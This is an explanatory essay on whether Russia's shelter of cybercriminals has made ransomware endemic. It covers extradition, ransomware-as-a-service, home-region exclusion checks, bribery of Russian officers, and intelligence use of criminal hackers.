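# State shelter for cybercriminals, and whether it made cybercrime permanent

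## What is a safe haven for cybercriminals, and what would make their crime endemic?

A safe haven for cybercriminals is a territory whose authorities do not stop, prosecute or hand over people who commit computer crimes against victims abroad. The authorities may lack the means, take bribes, or choose to leave the offenders alone. Western governments apply the term mostly to Russia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, American prosecutors unsealed charges in July 2026 against three residents of St. Petersburg for renting servers to ransomware gangs, and a senior official spoke of their "overseas haven". A common view is that such havens have made cybercrime permanent. Testing that view requires terms from criminal law and the study of disease.

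One German case has most of the elements of a safe haven. In 2020 criminals extorted Düsseldorf University Hospital with DoppelPaymer, a type of ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). In 2023 German police, working with the FBI, Ukrainian authorities and the EU police agency Europol, identified eleven people linked to the group behind it, as Courthouse News' *European police, FBI bust international cybercrime gang* reports. Officers raided addresses in Germany and Ukraine. They could not reach three alleged leaders, Igor Turashev, Irina Zemlianikina and Igor Garshin, who police believe are in Russia, according to SecurityWeek's *Police Looking for Russian Suspects Following DoppelPaymer Ransomware Crackdown*. TechTarget reported that German police accuse Turashev of administering the group's malware and computer systems, and Zemlianikina of running the site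 used to threaten to publish victims' data.

American prosecutors had already charged Turashev in November 2019 over an earlier program called Dridex, as Alder notes. Two years later, the BBC's *Evil Corp* looked for him and found three companies registered in his name, all with offices in a prestigious Moscow skyscraper. Russian police did not want him for anything. The German and American accusations have not been tested at trial, which would require his presence.

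### How ransomware groups divide the work

The US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* describes the steps of a ransomware attack. Kaseya sells software that other organisations use to manage their computers. Prosecutors allege that in July 2021 attackers planted ransomware called REvil in a Kaseya product, which spread it to customers' computers, where REvil encrypted their data. A text file on each computer directed the victim to a page with a ransom demand and a cryptocurrency address. Victims who paid received a decryption key. If they refused, the attackers typically published the stolen data or claimed to have sold it.

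Few groups do all of this alone. Under ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the software and the payment site, while affiliates break into victims' networks and split the proceeds with it. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, traces one such programme, GandCrab, from its start in January 2018 to its apparent relaunch as REvil the next year. Other criminals sold core groups and affiliates stolen access to company networks, tools that hid the malware from virus scanners, and laundering of the ransoms. The business's earnings are uncertain. Krebs on Security gives more than $2 billion for GandCrab alone, while the wanted notice for its alleged leader, EU Most Wanted's *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (2026), gives several hundred million euros for GandCrab and REvil together.

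The affiliate model was still in use in November 2026, when Krebs on Security (2026) called Qilin the world's most active affiliate programme, with at least 365 claimed victims in three months. It followed clues about Qilin's administrator to a man in St. Petersburg. Because the work is divided, a haven does not need to shelter everyone involved. Affiliates can live, and go to prison, in countries that enforce the law, while the people who write the software stay where police leave them alone and recruit replacements.

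### Extradition and mutual legal assistance

Extradition is one state's formal surrender of a suspect to another for trial, usually under a treaty. The REvil investigation allows a close comparison of cases with and without it. American prosecutors charged two men with similar offences in separate indictments. Polish authorities arrested one of them, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, in October 2021, and the US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas* records his arrival in an American court. The other, Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian, stayed abroad. The Americans seized $6.1 million that they traced to him but did not gain custody of him.

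Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. Refusal alone is not shelter, because the state can try the suspect at home, but it does mean offenders are most at risk when they travel or live abroad. Vasinskyi, for example, was a Ukrainian in Poland. In November 2026, Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh national whom prosecutors accuse of extorting hospitals and schools, to the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026).

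Mutual legal assistance is one state's formal help with another's investigation, such as searching a house, questioning a witness, or passing on bank or server records. Investigators often need it before they know whom to extradite. In the REvil case, the Justice Department credited Ukrainian police and prosecutors with making searches and interviews possible in several countries. Promised help can also achieve little. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) follows FBI agents who repeatedly travelled to Ukraine on a case in which both Kyiv and Moscow had promised to help. Some of the information behind the American charges against Turashev's group dates from 2010, when Russian police still worked with their American colleagues, according to the BBC.

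### How far the state itself is involved

Havens differ in what the authorities know, want and do. The possibilities run roughly from least to most involvement:

- Unable to act. After the Soviet collapse, the successor states often lacked the resources to police computer crime, and some had no adequate laws against it until the 2000s, as Rodeheffer (2025), in *Lawless Cyberspace*, recounts.
- Corrupted. Officials protect offenders for private gain, against their own state's law. A police chief who takes a cut from a local fraud ring would be the plain case.
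- Tolerant. The authorities could act but do not, so long as the victims are foreign. "If you steal something from Americans, that's fine," is how the head of a Moscow internet institute described Russia's rule to Bajak (2021), in *The Kremlin is providing a safe harbor for ransomware*.
- Using the criminals. American authorities say that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the hacking group Evil Corp, began working for Russia's security service, the FSB, in 2017 and had the task of acquiring confidential documents.
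- Committing the crime itself. North Korea is the usual example: Bajak contrasts it with Russia, whose government showed no sign of profiting directly from ransomware.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Yakubets's father-in-law is a former senior FSB officer, so Yakubets may be free partly because of family connections, as well as policy and his usefulness. *Dark Covenant*, by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, sorts links between the Russian state and criminals differently, into direct ties, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement.

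From outside, inability and tolerance can look the same, because nobody gets arrested in either case. Recorded Future concludes that Russia tolerates its cybercriminals, on the grounds that the state has strong surveillance and contacts among them, so it can see much of what they do and could shut it down. This reasoning is persuasive for Russia today, but it would be much weaker for Russia in the 1990s, and it fails for places such as Transnistria, the breakaway part of Moldova, where a lack of international recognition keeps foreign police out. A state's position can also change. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (Recorded Future, 2025) describes Russia moving from tolerating cybercriminals towards managing them as a market.

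### Endemic, controlled, eliminated, eradicated

Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it is constantly present in a population at a fairly stable level, with no expected end. An endemic disease can be deadly, and it can sometimes be eradicated. Smallpox was endemic in much of the world until vaccination ended it.

*The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) defines the possible responses to a disease, using terms that a workshop of specialists had worked out the year before. Control means reducing the disease to a "locally acceptable level" through efforts that must then continue, as with diarrhoeal disease. Elimination means reducing new cases to zero in a defined area, again with continuing effort, as with tetanus in newborns. Eradication means reducing new cases to zero permanently and worldwide, after which the effort can stop, and smallpox was then the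 only example.

Parts of this apply well to crime. Dowdle considers a disease a better candidate for eradication when the microbe has no reservoir, meaning no other place to survive out of reach of treatment. A safe haven works like a reservoir, because offenders there can keep attacking countries that have arrested their own offenders. But Dowdle adds that a disease with a reservoir can still be eradicated if effective tools can reach the reservoir, and that new tools can make it possible to eradicate a disease once thought ineradicable. He also warns that a campaign can fail because of war or because some countries do not follow the common strategy.

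The comparison with disease fails on geography, because people catch a disease where it is present, while a ransomware victim and the attacker may be on different continents. "Eliminating" cybercrime in Germany could therefore mean that no offenders live there or that nobody there suffers an attack, and the police can achieve the first without the second. A rival proposal published by the CDC, the American public health agency, would replace elimination with "regional eradication" and let a region drop its defences once the risk of importing the disease is gone. Online, that risk remains as long as offenders are active anywhere.

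Criminals also make decisions. They move to other targets or methods when enforcement tightens, which criminologists call displacement. Microbes adapt too, but criminals can offer a government something in return for protection. Cybercrime is also hard to measure. Eradicating a disease requires tests good enough to find the last cases, whereas estimates of what cybercrime costs range from the hundreds of millions to the trillions, according to *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024).

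No country has eliminated theft or fraud, with or without foreign shelter, so the survival of some cybercrime would not be evidence that havens made it permanent. It is more useful to ask whether governments could control or eliminate a particular form, such as ransomware run by organised groups, if every state made arrests.

### Four claims in one

The argument that state shelter made cybercrime permanent joins four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

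1. Shelter exists. Some states could act against people who attack foreigners, and do not.
2. Shelter keeps the crime going. With fewer havens there would be markedly less of it.
3. Shelter rules out eradication. No other measure can make up for the missing arrests, and with the arrests the crime could end.
4. Shelter breeds acceptance. Governments have settled for living with cybercrime because the offenders are out of reach.

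Evidence that shelter exists is the easiest to find. Police and prosecutors have identified the alleged heads of several large groups and their home towns, including Daniil Shchukin of REvil, from Krasnodar, and Dmitry Khoroshev of LockBit, from Voronezh. American prosecutors accuse Khoroshev of extorting at least $100 million, as Krebs on Security (2024) reported. German police named a third alleged head, Oleg Nefedov of Black Basta, whom they believe to be living in Russia, according to CyberScoop. However, these identifications do not establish a policy of shelter, and German police say that Shchukin may travel.

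The causal claims are harder to establish, because they compare the world with one that has no havens. Security researchers told the BBC that the attacks would not go away as long as hackers could flourish in Russia. Their statement does not separate persistence from being impossible to eradicate. Shelter might prolong ransomware by years, and better defences or curbs on ransom payments might still end it. Whether shelter leads states to accept cybercrime is a separate question. Health authorities accept a certain level of diarrhoeal disease with no foreign government to blame, and states may tolerate cybercrime for similarly ordinary reasons, such as the cost of fighting it.

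### The World Cybercrime Index

Testing these claims requires knowing where the offenders live. Technical traces are a poor guide, since an attacker in Romania can work through hijacked computers in the United States. Bruce and colleagues therefore surveyed professionals who track offenders. They contacted 245 investigators and intelligence professionals, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. For each of five types of crime, the experts could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country they had named from 1 to 10 on the impact of its cybercrime and on the professionalism and technical skill of its offenders.

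A country's score for one type of crime is its average rating multiplied by the share of the 92 experts who nominated it, then by ten, for a maximum of 100. The overall index applies the same method across all five types. Russia scored 81 for attacks and extortion, the category that includes ransomware, so at least 75 of the 92 experts must have nominated it, even if they all rated it ten out of ten.

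| Rank | Country | Overall | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.39 | 81.34 | 21.70 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.44 | 50.76 | 11.20 |
| 3 | China | 27.86 | 24.24 | 15.83 |
| 4 | United States | 25.01 | 17.68 | 22.72 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.28 | 8.41 | 52.17 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.83 | 9.17 | 13.15 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.61 | 25.33 | 2.17 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.01 | 4.75 | 7.86 |
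| 9 | Brazil | 8.93 | 8.77 | 7.28 |
| 10 | India | 6.13 | 3.62 | 12.75 |

A country can evidently produce a great deal of cybercrime without its government protecting the people who commit it, so the list is not a list of safe havens. The United States and the United Kingdom, in fourth and eighth place, prosecute hackers routinely. Romania arrested two REvil suspects in 2021. Ukraine, in second place, extradited the Armenian Karen Vardanyan to the United States in June 2025 over attacks with the Ryuk ransomware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Armenian National Extradited to the United States Faces Federal Charges*. He later pleaded guilty, Muncaster (2026) reports in *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*. Giving up a foreigner is easier than giving up a citizen, but Ukrainian police also took part in the DoppelPaymer raids and the REvil searches.

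Of the survey's 92 experts, 66 came from Europe or North America and only 3 from South America. The scores are not adjusted for population, which helps large countries rank higher. The answers also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bruce and colleagues told participants to exclude state-based attackers, but accept that the results may include criminals whom corrupt officials protect. The scores cannot separate those criminals from the rest.

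Russia's wide lead in extortion fits the idea that shelter matters, but it could have other explanations. Rodeheffer points to the Soviet Union's heavy investment in mathematical training and the unemployment its specialists faced in the 1990s. Ukraine inherited much the same conditions, and it is the only other country to score above 50 for attacks and extortion.

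## On what terms does Russia leave its cybercriminals alone?

Hacking is a crime in Russia, and Russian police sometimes arrest people for it. Criminals who live there therefore depend on officials choosing not to enforce the law. No Russian authority has published the conditions. Researchers infer them from whom the police arrest, whom they leave alone, and what the criminals forbid one another to do. Justin Sherman, who runs a Washington advisory firm, gives a compact version in DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back*. He describes an unspoken "social contract" with three terms:

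- Aim mainly at foreigners.
- Do not undermine the Kremlin's geopolitical aims.
- Respond when the Russian government asks for something.

### The evidence for each term

The rule about foreign victims has the best evidence, because the criminals write it down. Rodeheffer found it in the rules of Russian-language criminal forums and in advertisements for malware. Arrests fit the rule too. In most of the rare cases that become public, Sherman notes, the hackers had stolen from Russians or targeted them. The gang behind a program called Lurk, for instance, planted malicious banners on websites that Russian bank employees visited, and stole about 3 billion rubles ($32 million). Police arrested the gang, and 21 members went to prison in 2022. Some criminals still risk targeting Russians and, according to Rodeheffer, use Russia to test methods that they and others later use worldwide.

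The evidence that criminals must not get in the Kremlin's way is more indirect. Conti, a large ransomware group, declared its support for the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and withdrew the statement two days later. An expert on state hacking told Rodeheffer that the security services had probably made it clear that ransomware groups should be more discreet. That is a guess, and Conti may instead have withdrawn the statement because it had Ukrainian members, who, according to one theory, later leaked the group's chats in anger over the war.

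DarkSide, another ransomware group, also tried to stay out of politics. In May 2021 its attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for nearly a week. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that the group then called itself "apolitical" and promised to check every company its affiliates wanted to attack. DarkSide evidently saw danger in an international incident, but it may have feared Washington more than Moscow. It soon announced that it was closing because it had lost its servers and bitcoin.

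There is good evidence that some cybercriminals work for Russia's intelligence services, but it is less clear that they must accept such requests to be left alone. A hacker might take the work for money, out of patriotism or to shorten a prison sentence. To show that protection depends on accepting, one would need to know what happens to those who refuse. Recorded Future asserts that the services use their police powers to harass criminals who give them too little support. It bases much of its account on leaked chats, in which criminals can describe pressure but seldom know the reason for it.

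### Home-region exclusion

Criminals build the rule against local victims into their software. Almost all ransomware has such a safeguard, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Before doing any damage, the program checks the computer's installed languages and keyboard layouts against a list in its code. The list mostly matches the members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. If the program finds a listed language, such as Russian, it shuts down without installing itself.

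DarkSide and other Russian-language ransomware-as-a-service programmes have also long barred their affiliates from attacking computers in Russia, Ukraine and a number of neighbouring countries. The ban deters affiliates who might choose a local target, while the software check also stops accidental infections, such as malware spreading from a foreign company to its Moscow office.

The check is crude because it detects a computer's settings, not its location. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the investigations firm Unit 221B, told KrebsOnSecurity that people elsewhere could add a Russian keyboard to their computers as a "vaccine". If enough of them did so, she argued, the criminals would have to choose between losing income and losing their legal protection. The trick does not replace ordinary security, since plenty of malware ignores location. One version of DarkSide that the security company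 Mandiant analysed did not check the language. A group that drops the check has to rely on its affiliates to obey the ban.

The rule against attacking certain countries probably began as the criminals' own precaution against local police, whatever use the Russian state later made of it. In 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea, they were still sparing Ukraine. Fear of the police explains that better than deference to the Kremlin, because many of the gangs had members in Ukraine, who had the same reason as their Russian colleagues to avoid creating victims at home. KrebsOnSecurity dates the rule to the earliest days of organised cybercrime and describes its purpose as keeping local authorities away.

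A more recent change looks more political. Recorded Future reports that between May 2024 and September 2025, ransomware operators were blocking attacks on the BRICS countries, a group of large non-Western economies, as well as on the CIS. It lists the protected BRICS members as Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Over the same period, it counted at least 21 new ransomware programmes that openly sought affiliates.

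Recorded Future argues that criminals avoid harming countries friendly to Russia so as not to lose their protection at home. This is plausible, because ties between former Soviet countries would not explain why Brazil or Ethiopia is spared. Criminals could have a different reason for sparing some of the other countries, though. Russian criminals travel to the Emirates, for example, and would not want the police there looking for them. Operators also demand that affiliates follow the rule, but affiliates may not always comply.

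### Why Russia neither extradites them nor tries them

Article 61 of the Russian constitution forbids the state to extradite Russian citizens. It does not cover foreigners living in Russia and, like similar rules elsewhere, it does not stop Russian courts from trying citizens whose victims are abroad.

Russia has the laws it needs to prosecute cybercriminals. Alexander Sukharenko, a Russian crime researcher, surveyed them in 2019 for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. Chapter 28 of the Criminal Code covers computer crimes, and separate articles cover fraud committed by computer or with electronic payments. A person who attacks an American hospital from an apartment in Krasnodar commits the act on Russian soil.

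Courts seldom use these laws, even for crimes against Russians. From 2011 to 2018 the authorities registered 18,333 offences under Chapter 28 and identified only 4,100 offenders. Between 2013 and 2018 courts convicted about 1,300 people of cybercrimes, a little over 200 a year, and about 600 more of computer fraud. Most of the 1,300 received suspended sentences because they had no criminal record or had agreed to compensate their victims. Sukharenko blames the lack of arrests on anonymity, crimes that cross borders and a shortage of trained investigators.

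Ordinary weak policing, then, explains some of the impunity, but not that of suspects such as Shchukin and Yakubets. Foreign investigators have already named them, so Russian police would only have to open a case.

Russian authorities generally do not investigate a local hacker unless a person or company inside the country files a complaint, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and foreign victims rarely file one. This is one common explanation for why Russia leaves such hackers alone, but the police can act without a domestic complaint when they want to. In the city of Perm, they began investigating after the FBI told them about a group selling stolen American card data, according to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*. They found the website, identified the sellers, made a test purchase and detained six suspects in February 2022. The lack of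 a complaint therefore seems to be a convenient reason not to act, since the law does not appear to require one.

Getting evidence is a more serious difficulty. The victims, their computers and often the payment records are abroad, so a Russian prosecutor would need help from foreign police. Russia has not joined the main treaty for such help, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Sukharenko writes that it objected mainly to a provision that lets foreign investigators reach data stored in another country. Russia has instead promoted its own proposals at the United Nations, as well as a separate agreement, signed by CIS members in 2018, on exchanging information and running joint operations. The agreement is useful against criminals who attack Russians from Kazakhstan, but does little for victims in countries outside the CIS, such as Germany.

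Officers who cooperate with foreigners may also put themselves in danger. In 2019 a Moscow court sentenced Sergey Mikhailov, who had worked in the FSB's cyber branch, to 22 years for treason. Ruslan Stoyanov, a former expert at the security company Kaspersky Lab, received 14 years. They had reportedly sold the FBI confidential files from an investigation into the businessman Pavel Vrublevsky (Meduza, *Russian military court sentences two former cybersecurity officials*, 2019). The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence, and selling secret files is very different from answering an official request. Even so, a careful officer might decide to have as little contact with American investigators as possible.

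Prosecuting such a suspect therefore takes effort and carries some risk, and the people who would benefit live in other countries. An official may also be able to make money by not prosecuting.

### Buying a roof

Russians call a protector a *krysha*, or roof. The word covers gangsters who protect a shop as well as officials who protect a gangster. For a cybercriminal, a roof is an official who ignores the hacking and intervenes if someone else arrests the hacker.

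The largest known payment went to Marat Tambiev, an officer of the Investigative Committee, the agency that handles serious criminal cases. He headed a department in central Moscow and was responsible for the case against members of Infraud, a group that traded in stolen card data. Investigators accused him of taking 1,032 bitcoin from three of them in April 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). Tambiev had kept photographs of the keys to his bitcoin wallets on his laptop. The suspects in the Infraud case received conditional sentences.

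In testimony quoted in ForkLog's *More than 650 BTC go missing in Moscow investigator’s Bitcoin-bribe case*, one of the three, Mark Bergman, said Tambiev had proposed to the group's lawyer that they split all the hackers' bitcoin equally. In return, Tambiev would not freeze the rest. The group agreed. Investigators valued the bribe at about €18 million at January 2023 prices. By the time a court jailed Tambiev for 16 years, it was worth around $73 million, according to Deccan Herald's *Bitcoin bribe worth $73 million lands Russian investigator in jail*, and Russian media called the amount five times the previous record. Much of the difference comes from bitcoin's rise in price.

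Some officers steal from the hackers they investigate. Dmitry Demin, an FSB lieutenant colonel in the Samara region, received the case of Anton Mochalov, who had hacked computers to get into people's cryptocurrency wallets. After his arrest, Mochalov gave the officers his passwords and explained how his system worked. Demin later admitted stealing 68 bitcoin from him, according to ForkLog's *Former FSB officer admits stealing 68 BTC from a hacker*. The powers that let an officer sell protection to hackers also let him steal from them, because a hacker in this position can hardly complain.

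Relatives can offer better terms, because a family tie does not depend on regular payment and is harder for a rival agency to break. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former FSB officer who now runs a private security company. *SAD i UK javno povezuju bivšeg FSB-ovca s ruskim hakerima*, Dobrynin's article for Radio Free Europe, reports that American and British authorities have publicly tied Benderskiy to Evil Corp. Sherman writes that Benderskiy protected his son-in-law from prosecution.

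Claims about political patrons are weaker. Recorded Future considers it likely that Vladimir Plotnikov, a member of parliament from Perm, gave some protection to members of Conti. It relies on another researcher's statement that he took several private flights to Dubai with them. If true, this would show that they knew each other, but not that he did anything to keep them out of prison.

Whoever provides a hacker's protection, or "roof", can shield him only from investigators they control, and three agencies can investigate hackers in Russia. The FSB handles state security and has its own cyber officers, the Interior Ministry runs the police, including a computer crime department, and the Investigative Committee is separate from both. In leaked chats, some members of Conti described the intelligence services as neutral or sympathetic, but thought the police were on the same side as the Americans.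 They wrote this around the time of the limited cooperation between Russia and the United States that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack. A criminal who has paid an FSB officer may therefore still have to worry about the police.

### The officer who could not deliver

Grigory Tsaregorodtsev headed a counterintelligence department of the FSB in Perm. In April 2024 a court there sentenced him to nine years in a penal colony for taking $1.7 million from the card sellers the police had arrested in 2022. The sellers' online shops included Ferum Shop, Sky-Fraud and Trump's Dumps.

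Sources differ on who approached whom. Sherman writes that Tsaregorodtsev discovered the group in 2016 and asked for a bribe, while KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that the hackers were looking for protection. Either way, the group already had a connection to the FSB. One of the hackers, Artem Zaitsev, co-owned the company that had registered the shops' web addresses, and that company reportedly also supplied services to the local FSB office.

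After the arrests, Tsaregorodtsev reportedly told the hackers he could have their case transferred and they would soon be free. They stayed in custody, and four of them told the authorities about him. Officers seized 100 gold bars, about $154,000 in cash, property and expensive cars. The court also fined him 320 million rubles, twice the bribe, and stripped him of his rank of major.

His lawyers argued that he had committed fraud, not bribery, because he had failed to provide the protection he sold. They were seeking a lesser charge, and the court convicted him of bribery, so Sherman may be reading too much into the argument by taking it as a sign of how normal such payments are. The hackers' sentences are better evidence. Zaitsev got three and a half years and another hacker, Alexander Kovalev, got four. The four who had cooperated left with probation, correctional labour or credit for time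 served. Russian media reported that the hackers were "satisfied".

The hackers' arrest does not fit the usual terms, because they had stolen from Americans and had paid. Sherman considers several explanations: Washington asked for the arrest, the Kremlin wanted to look tough on crime, or many of the shops' customers were Russians hiding purchases from financial regulators. He does not claim to know which is right. The last would fit the terms, because the group would have been causing trouble for the Russian state.

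Sherman argues that the FSB let the officer fall to preserve the value of the protection its other officers sell. In his account, once the Interior Ministry had arrested the hackers, the FSB had to decide whether to defend him. If it had saved an officer who took money and delivered nothing, other criminals might have concluded that FSB protection was worthless.

A more ordinary explanation fits the facts at least as well as this argument. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the FSB's internal affairs officers became suspicious when Tsaregorodtsev took too close an interest in the case, and the FSB arrested him. He was a major in a provincial city, with no powerful relative or foreign intelligence operation to make him worth defending. His conviction is also unlikely to have reassured anyone, because a criminal reading about it would learn that paying an FSB officer had failed to keep six people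 out of custody.

### Managed from above or bought from below?

Recorded Future and Sherman agree that Russia protects some cybercriminals and not others, and Rodeheffer's independent account agrees too. They disagree on who decides.

Recorded Future argues that the Russian state increasingly sets the terms. The company dates the shift from tolerance to a "managed market" to 2023, and holds that a criminal's protection now depends on his political value. Its main evidence is the contrast between Conti, whose leaders Russia has left largely undisturbed, and the money-laundering services Cryptex and UAPS. Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests over those services in October 2024, about a week after Western governments had acted against them. Recorded Future reasons that nobody could prepare an operation of that size in a week, so the investigators must have been watching for some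 time and moved when foreign pressure made it worthwhile.

The timing shows that at least one agency knew about the services and waited, but not that anyone in the Kremlin had decided to keep them in reserve. The investigators could have been building a case, collecting bribes, or waiting for permission.

The theory is also hard to disprove. Recorded Future treats a lack of arrests as a sign of protection, occasional arrests as "governance of the market", and light sentences as reassurance to other criminals, so almost anything the Russian authorities do would count as managing the market. A test needs a prediction that could fail, for example that criminals with intelligence value stay free even after robbing Russians. The Lurk case may contradict that prediction. One Lurk member published material alleging that the FSB had recruited the gang to hack the American Democratic Party. If he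 was telling the truth, the work did not keep the gang out of prison, although no FSB officer is known to have been punished for it.

Recorded Future sells information about these threats, and a coordinated adversary makes a more compelling product than corrupt mid-ranking officers acting separately. Its judgements therefore need checking, but this is no reason to dismiss them. The report is also less one-sided than its headline, since it accepts that criminals most likely pay the security services for protection and that bribery and rivalry between agencies complicate the relationship.

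Sherman calls the FSB's dealings with cybercriminals "certainly not top-down". He stresses that criminals seek out patrons themselves and that officials take money for themselves. The cases of Tsaregorodtsev, Tambiev and Demin support his view. The three men worked for two agencies in three cities, and there is no sign that any of them served a larger political purpose. Tambiev's customers seem to have been treated leniently because they paid him in bitcoin, not because the state had a use for them.

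Each side draws on a skewed sample, however. Corrupt officers appear in court because they acted for themselves and got caught, and an officer who sheltered a gang on orders would probably never stand trial. Leaked chats reveal most about Conti, one of the largest and best-connected groups, and its dealings with officials may differ from those of a gang of ten people.

A leak in October 2026 exposed messages from another group, the Russia-based Silent Ransom Group. Martin (2026) examined thousands of them in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*. The group steals data from American law firms, sometimes by sending recruits into their offices disguised as computer technicians. Its records list about 50 organisations and roughly $200 million in payments, a figure that nobody outside the group has confirmed.

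Its members boasted of contacts such as a veteran linked to the Wagner mercenary company. When their leader raised the idea of targeting an employee of an American military contractor, another member replied that the Russian Defence Ministry could pay, and added a laughing face. Martin found no evidence that the ministry had contacted the group, given it orders or paid it. This is only one group, and members might arrange protection by telephone or in person. But a gang can apparently earn a great deal from American victims without the state directing its work. The article is some of the better evidence against a strong version of Recorded Future's theory, although Recorded Future owns The Record, which published it.

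The two readings are compatible if they describe different levels of the same system. The leadership in Moscow does not need to assign protectors to gangs if it keeps hacking illegal but shows no interest in foreign victims. Any officer with jurisdiction over a hacker can then sell him protection, because the officer can choose whether to prosecute and few superiors will ask why he did not. He could promise little if the government always prosecuted, and hackers would not need to pay him if hacking foreigners were legal.

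On this account, the rule about foreign victims and the Kremlin's interests set the limits, and money, relatives and luck determine most of what happens within them. This fits Rodeheffer's description of how the security services at first collected occasional protection money, then began to seek the hackers' cooperation from around the Russo-Georgian war of 2008. They evidently kept taking money as well, since Tsaregorodtsev was taking bribes years later.

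The balance between the two affects what foreign governments could achieve through a deal with Moscow. An order from the Kremlin could probably put a few famous suspects in prison quickly, since the authorities know who they are. Ending the trade in protection would require Russia to police its own officers in cities like Perm and Samara, and to keep doing so when only foreigners are complaining.

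## What does the Russian state get from them in return?

Bribes go to individual officers, so if the Russian state itself gains from leaving cybercriminals alone, it must gain in some other way, such as through stolen documents, skilled labour or damage to its rivals. Most of the evidence comes from four cases: a network of hijacked computers called GameOver Zeus, the theft of Yahoo's account data, the group Evil Corp, and leaked chats from two closely linked groups, Trickbot and Conti. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) also looks for political patterns in the timing of thousands of attacks.

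Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) sorts links between the Russian state and cybercriminals into three kinds. A direct link is a precise connection between a state institution and a criminal, as when an intelligence officer recruits a hacker. A link is indirect when nobody can establish such a connection, but there are clear signs that the state is using the criminals' people or equipment. In a tacit agreement, the criminals act on their own, their choice of victims or timing suits the state, and the authorities look away.

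These categories depend as much on the available evidence as on the relationship itself, since a link classed as indirect may be a direct one that nobody has proved. The tacit category is also very broad, because almost any unpunished attack on a Western company could fit it. Recorded Future even includes malware such as NotPetya, which hit Ukraine in 2017 disguised as ransomware. State hackers were probably behind it, and they could imitate criminals without the criminals' agreement.

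### GameOver Zeus

Evgeniy Bogachev, known online as Slavik, wrote ZeuS, a program that steals banking passwords. From 2011 to 2014 his group used a version of it to run GameOver Zeus, a botnet (a network of infected computers under remote control) with about 200,000 machines at any one time. The group emptied company bank accounts, causing estimated losses of $100 million.

*GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), an investigation for the security company Fox-IT, found that some of the botnet's operators used commands that searched infected computers for government secrets. In Georgia, they searched for staff of the foreign intelligence service and the interior ministry, and for documents with secrecy markings. Turkish searches from 2013 combined words such as "Russian mercenaries" and "Syria". After a pro-Western government took power in Ukraine in 2014, operators switched one botnet from bank fraud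 to infecting Ukrainian computers and searching them for politically sensitive material.

The searches are good technical evidence that somebody used a criminal botnet to spy on subjects of interest to Moscow, but they do not show who received the results. Sandee thought Bogachev was probably involved, because Bogachev had set up the relevant control servers and had full access to them. Sandee suggested this work might have earned Bogachev protection, but called that speculation. Bogachev could also have gathered secrets on his own initiative and looked for a buyer.

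The New York Times' *Russian Espionage Piggybacks on a Cybercriminal's Hacking* (2017) quotes Bogachev's file at the Ukrainian interior ministry, which describes him as working under the supervision of a special FSB unit. The quoted line gives no reason for the claim, and Ukraine was by then fighting Russian-backed forces. Austin Berglas, a former FBI supervisor, told the newspaper that the "most powerful argument" for Bogachev being a Russian asset was that he remained free. But bribery or indifference could also explain his freedom, so it does not show what the state received in return.

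Recorded Future classifies the case as indirect, which seems right. Berglas said his agents came closest to proving a link between hackers and Russian intelligence in another investigation. While monitoring an infected computer, they saw a suspect send a copy of his passport to someone they believed was a Russian intelligence agent.

### The Yahoo indictment

In the Yahoo hacking case, a grand jury charged two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior, Igor Sushchin, and two other men over a conspiracy that began in January 2014, according to *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors say the officers hired the other two, criminal hackers Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov, and gained access to a database of at least 500 million Yahoo accounts.

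Belan's alleged role shows how such an exchange could work. American prosecutors charged him in 2012, and a European country arrested him the next year, but he escaped to Russia before it could extradite him. According to Nershi and Grossman's account of the indictment, Russia did not arrest him when the United States and Interpol asked, and the FSB officers recruited him instead. The officers obtained information about journalists and government officials. In return, they let Belan profit from the break-in and gave him information that helped him avoid arrest.

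Their FSB unit was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime, an American official said in KQED's *U.S. Indicts 2 Russian Security Officials Over Yahoo Hack*. The FSB could therefore learn whom to recruit from the FBI's requests for help. Milan Patel, a former technology chief of the FBI's cyber division, said that suspects whom the Americans named to their Russian colleagues would disappear, then turn up working for the Russian government.

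*Indictment Details Collusion Between Cyberthief and 2 Russian Spies* reports that some of the alleged victims were Russian officials, including an officer in the interior ministry's cybercrime unit. The FSB may have been spying on a rival agency, which could benefit the FSB without benefiting the Russian state as a whole.

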